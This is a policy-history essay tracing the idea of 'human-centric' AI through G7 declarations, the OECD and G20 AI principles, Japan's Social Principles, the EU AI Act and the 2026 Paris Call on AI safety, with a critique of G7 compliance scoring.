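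The summit discussed AI mainly in a working session with the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attention had moved to frontier models. Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the American government had ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two of its models on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide. Bitter finds that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the leaders' commitments at Évian than the 47% at Kananaskis, but that their substance more than compensated for the drop.

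One of Bitter's examples is weaker than it looks. He writes that the leaders agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The words come from the call on minors, where these measures are meant to track effects on children's safety, and the leaders say only that science and policymaking benefit from them.

Macron expected more from the working session. He told reporters that the participants had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would cooperate on frontier AI and set common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair's statement that the French presidency issued to record their discussion was more tentative. According to 春夏冬's summary, the ministers discussed systems that escape human control or help people make weapons, and considered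 several ways to coordinate better, including a dedicated high-level group. They did not decide to create the group. The summary includes no equivalent of "human-centric", though the statement itself may contain one.

On 9 November Macron obtained firmer wording from a different set of signatories. The text is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is not a G7 document. Nine governments signed it: four G7 members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) plus Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The other G7 countries, Germany, Italy and the United States, are not among the signatories. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

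This text does not use the phrase either, but its signatories went further on human control than the G7 had in any text that uses it. The developers committed to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training. They also promised to disclose known risks, and the governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris text has its own weaknesses, including no deadlines and no penalty for signatories that break their commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. But an outsider could at least ask a company whether it has a shutdown mechanism and expect a yes or no answer.

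### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group counts 23 commitments on AI that G7 leaders made in 2018, the first in its records. Its scores are the best-known evidence on whether G7 members keep their promises, but they provide very little evidence on the promise of human-centric AI.

The leaders made 315 commitments at Charlevoix, and Hou and colleagues report that the group selected 20 of them for both its interim and its final reports. None of the 20 came from the Common Vision, so the interim average of 76% does not show whether any government endeavoured to promote human-centric AI. The closest to that subject was a promise that workers would have access to the skills they need as new technologies change their jobs, and every member received full marks on it.

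The percentages also make compliance look better than it was. The group scores each member +1, 0 or −1, then converts the average to a scale on which 0 becomes 50%. If every member complied only partially with a commitment, it would still score 50%, and the 76% for Charlevoix corresponds to an average of +0.52.

A commitment on AI from the following year did receive a score. At Biarritz in August 2019, the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", to share research and best practices and bring international initiatives together. *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) gives all seven members and the EU +1, or 100%.

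The group had divided the promise into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share results, exploring ways to share best practices, and supporting the development of international best practices. Three of the four earned full marks and two earned a partial score. Setting up a working group or funding research could count as exploring. The scoring rules mention "human centric" values only as an example of a best practice that members might share, so a government could score 100% without doing anything about them.

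Some governments did more than the minimum. Canada's entry includes 10 million Canadian dollars over five years for a centre of expertise in Montreal, with another 5 million from Quebec. But a score only records that a government acted, not that it acted because of the G7 promise. For example, the first action credited to Canada is founding the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, with France and others. Byrd dates its founding to 26 August 2019, the day the leaders issued their promise and one day before the assessment period began.

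## How the OECD and the G20 took up the idea

The ministers at Turin ended their annex on AI by looking forward to more dialogue with support from the OECD. Soon afterwards, on 24 October, the OECD's deputy secretary-general wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (Frantz, 2017) that the G7 declaration had "mandated" the organisation to help ensure a dialogue on the need for a human-centric approach. "Mandated" is too strong for what the ministers wrote, and the OECD answers to its own members, most of which are not in the G7. Still, the article is the clearest sign that someone at the OECD took the Turin text as a reason to act.

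Frantz was announcing "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", a conference the OECD held in Paris on 26 and 27 October. The organisers almost certainly started work on it before Turin, which was only a month earlier, since CSISAC (2017), the council that represents civil society at the OECD, counted more than 40 speakers. The OECD had also held a half-day forum on AI in November 2016, according to its *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017).

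According to 市川 (2020), in *AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向*, a history and analysis of AI principles from Hitotsubashi University, Japan's communications ministry (MIC) reported on its draft guidelines at the 2016 forum. It then supported the Paris conference and presented its nine finished principles there.

The speakers in Paris used "human-centric" somewhat differently from the Turin declaration, which had presented human-centric AI as the driver of growth. The OECD's conference summary, *AI*, records that the speakers wanted policy to promote innovation and growth while also setting up "appropriate safeguards to ensure that AI systems are human-centric". They treated human-centric AI as something that growth might endanger and that governments therefore had to protect.

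### From a question mark to a Recommendation

In November 2017 the OECD's committee on digital economy policy approved only an analytical report, but in May 2018 it agreed to form an expert group to work out principles. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019: twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai.

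After the first meeting, it was still undecided what form the result would take. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018) includes a slide for members of parliament, dated 10 October 2018, that lists the work on principles as being "in view of OECD Council Recommendation on AI?" The experts' final paper, which the OECD later published, also proposed a common understanding of what an AI system is and the stages it goes through. The committee approved a draft Recommendation in March 2019, and the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time, which included the whole G7, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

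The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two main parts. In the first, the Council recommends that governments "promote and implement" five principles for trustworthy AI, and calls on everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's life to do the same. In substance, the principles are:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, and its gains should be widely shared;
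- AI should respect human-centred values and fairness;
- people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand and challenge its results;
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe;
- those who develop and run AI systems should answer for how they work.

The second part is for governments only. Its recommendations are to invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape a policy environment that helps bring trustworthy systems into use, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. Many are mild. For example, governments "should consider" long-term public investment. The wording on workers is firmer, since governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition, but they may choose which steps to take.

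The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is not legally binding. The OECD Council could have adopted a Decision instead, which would have bound every member that did not abstain. The current edition of the text describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adherents are expected to "do their best to implement". The 2020 edition used slightly stronger wording. It said that Recommendations had "great moral force" and that governments were expected to do their "utmost", and it noted that members who did not intend to comply usually abstained.

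The OECD's web post *Evolving with innovation* defends the choice of non-binding principles, arguing that countries differ in culture and economy and need room to adapt the principles at a manageable pace. The argument is reasonable, and the flexibility also suited Japan, which had argued against a binding text in 2017.

Unlike the ministers at Turin, the Council required its committee to review the Recommendation and report on progress within five years. The resulting report by the OECD (2024) counts 41 national AI strategies among 46 adherents, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. It also counts about 850 policy initiatives. Governments supply this information themselves, and many would presumably have written an AI strategy anyway as the technology spread. Better evidence of the Recommendation's influence is that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on its principles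 in their strategies. The next review is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and after that the Council requires one only every ten years.

### What happened to "human-centred values"

The Council used the Turin Declaration's term "human-centric" in the preamble, which gives reasons but makes no recommendations. There it recognised the need for a policy environment that "promotes a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI". It did not define "human-centric", although it defined five other terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders".

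Principle 1.2 is more useful. Under the heading "Human-centred values and fairness", the Council wrote that AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and then named what these include:

- freedom, dignity and autonomy;
- privacy, including the protection of personal data;
- equal treatment without discrimination;
- diversity, fairness and social justice;
- the rights of workers, as recognised internationally.

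Laws and court rulings in many countries cover several items on the list, such as data protection and non-discrimination. Someone could therefore use the list to object to a particular system, which nobody could do with the Turin sentence. But the list is still not a definition, and a company could dispute what social justice requires of a chatbot.

The Council changed this principle more than most when it revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) calls the amendments to this principle "substantial" and those to the other principles minor.

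| Principle 1.2 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy named after it |
| What AI actors should respect | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values | The same, plus "human-centred values" |
| List of values | Begins with freedom, dignity and autonomy | Begins with non-discrimination and equality; adds tackling misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies |
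| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |

In 2024 the Council moved "human-centred values" from the heading into the text, which made the phrase less informative. In 2019 it was the title of a list, so a reader could take the list as its meaning. The 2024 text made it one more thing to respect, alongside human rights and democratic values, and the Council did not indicate which of the listed values are human-centred but not covered by the other terms. Giardini and Fritz still treat the whole list as "human-centred values", as most readers probably will.

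The OECD's website post also explains why the drafters avoided the word "ethics". It argues that ethics depends on values that vary between cultures, which makes the term subjective, whereas "human-centred values, fairness, transparency, and explainability" are specific and lead to clear standards. The post carries a disclaimer that its authors do not necessarily speak for the OECD. The argument works well for transparency, since one can check whether a company has told people that they are dealing with an AI system, but badly for "human-centred values", which are also values and just as open to cultural disagreement. The post was presenting the 2024 update, in which the Council had just replaced that phrase in the heading with the rule of law and human rights.

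Two other changes concern human control. The 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the Council replaced this with "explicit or implicit objectives", so the principles can now apply to a system even if no person set its goals. In 2024 it added explicit wording, under safety rather than the human-centred heading, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Takaichi had put controllability on her list at Takamatsu eight years earlier, but the ministers at Turin had left it out.

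### The G20 version

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and used the position to take the principles to a larger group, made up of the G7 countries, the EU and other large economies. The G20's trade and digital ministers met at Tsukuba in June and attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. The leaders attached the same document to theirs at Osaka on 28 and 29 June. Both the ministers and the leaders spoke of a "human-centered" approach to AI and described the principles as "non-binding". According to 市川, the G20 principles are almost the same as the OECD's and include all five principles for trustworthy AI.

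Later writers have used different verbs for what the leaders did. The OECD writes in its background note to the Recommendation that they "welcomed" the principles, and in its 2024 report that they "endorsed" them. MIC's expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, writes in its *Report 2022* that the G20 "adopted" them. "Welcomed" is the weakest of the three verbs and the most reliable, because the leaders used it themselves.

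The G20 text mattered mainly because it reached more countries. Six G20 members had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation by the end of 2023: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Through the G20 they had accepted almost the same wording, including respect for human rights and democratic values.

The G20 governments probably did not all mean the same thing. On 17 June 2019, less than two weeks before the Osaka summit, a Chinese government committee published eight AI principles. As 市川 lists them, they include harmony, fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility, but human rights and democracy do not appear in the headings. Because nobody had the job of comparing the two sets of principles, a government could welcome the G20's and follow its own, so wide support for the G20 principles is weak evidence of close agreement.

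The Global Partnership on AI, which brings together governments, companies and experts, began with similar language. The Conference toward AI Network Society describes the partnership's purpose as "responsible AI" based on a "human-centered approach". It says the partnership was established in June 2020, ten months after the founding date given in the G7 Research Group's report on Biarritz. The partnership grew out of a plan for an international panel on AI that the French and Canadian governments announced in 2018.

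### The same word in Tokyo and Brussels

Japan's central government had its own use for "human-centric", independent of the G7. MIC's panel dates the plan behind "Society 5.0", the government's "human-centered society", to 22 January 2016, three months before the G7 meeting in Takamatsu and twenty months before the one in Turin.

In 2018 Japan's Cabinet Office convened 25 experts to write principles for AI in such a society, and the government adopted them on 29 March 2019 as the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The first of the seven, "The Human-Centric Principle", explains "human-centric" in more detail than any G7 text does. Under it, AI must not infringe the human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. People "must judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI, and they should not become over-dependent on it or use it to manipulate other people's decisions.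 Those who develop, supply and use AI should answer for the consequences, and systems should be easy enough to use that nobody is left behind.

One can disagree with these tests, but they can be applied to specific uses of AI. A shopping site that uses AI to steer customers into choices they would not otherwise make would arguably fail the test on manipulation. However, the principles are non-binding, and much of the document is about preparing Japan to use more AI.

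市川 reports that the experts were meant to contribute to the G7 and OECD discussions, and that officials wanted principles ready for the 2019 summits. In the introduction, the Japanese government cites a draft by the European Commission's expert group for its definition of AI. It does not refer to Turin there or in the Human-Centric Principle.

The European Commission came to the subject later but moved faster. An ethics advisory group called for common principles in March 2018, citing work by engineers, companies and the University of Montreal but none from Japan. The Commission then appointed 52 experts, who received more than 500 comments on a draft and published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The first of their seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The Commission published a policy paper alongside the guidelines, titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric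 Artificial Intelligence*. Commission officials knew the phrase because the Commission had taken part at Turin, but the ethics group had started from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Public Finance Focus' *AI ‘must put people first’* (2019) reports that the Commission also backed the OECD principles in May 2019.

市川 points out that people can want human oversight for two reasons. Some hold that a machine should never make certain decisions in place of a person, however capable it is. Others think that today's systems are too limited to be left alone. The word "human-centric" is compatible with both views. 市川 takes the second, under which the case for oversight weakens as AI improves.

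The European Commission proposed a law in a white paper of February 2020 and published a draft in April 2021, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 1 lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric" and trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies' duties are in other articles, such as Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, and Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Regulators can fine companies for breaking these rules, but not simply for failing to be human-centric, because the Act creates no separate duty to be so. The purpose stated in Article 1 may still guide a court when another article is unclear.

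The OECD's clearest contribution to this law was a technical one, its revised definition of an "AI system". The EU adopted that definition, as did the Council of Europe in its convention on AI. Legislators had a practical reason to borrow it, since a definition settles which products a law covers.

### How much came from Turin?

The OECD's own history of the Recommendation starts with the 2016 forum, continues with the Paris conference and the expert group, and does not mention Turin. The Conference toward AI Network Society traces the international discussion to Takamatsu and then mentions talks at the G7 and OECD, without singling out Turin. 市川 gives most of the credit to MIC and believes that its lobbying of the OECD led to the 2019 principles. He discusses the Turin annex only briefly and notes that it contains no principles.

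Japanese writers have a reason to emphasise Japan's part, but Frantz, an outside source, supports their account. In the article that mentions the G7 "mandate", he also called Japan "a strong voice" for an international dialogue and recalled its proposal at Takamatsu. MIC's presence at both early OECD events is also harder to explain if Turin started the work.

The wording is somewhat stronger evidence of Turin's influence. The phrase "human-centric approach" appears in both the Turin annex and the OECD preamble. When the OECD adopted the principles, its secretary-general, Ángel Gurría, wanted AI systems designed in a way that "respects our values and laws", and the Turin ministers had asked for an approach in harmony with "our laws, our policies and our values". All seven G7 governments were OECD members and could have brought the language with them. But by 2019 "human-centric" was also in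 use in Tokyo and Brussels, and speakers at the Paris conference had used it too, so the shared wording does not establish whether it came to the OECD from Turin.

Turin's most plausible contribution was political. Seven large members had asked in writing for the OECD's help with AI, which would have helped officials who already wanted to do the work argue for it. The effect was limited, since France and the United States did not speak in support of the work in November 2017.
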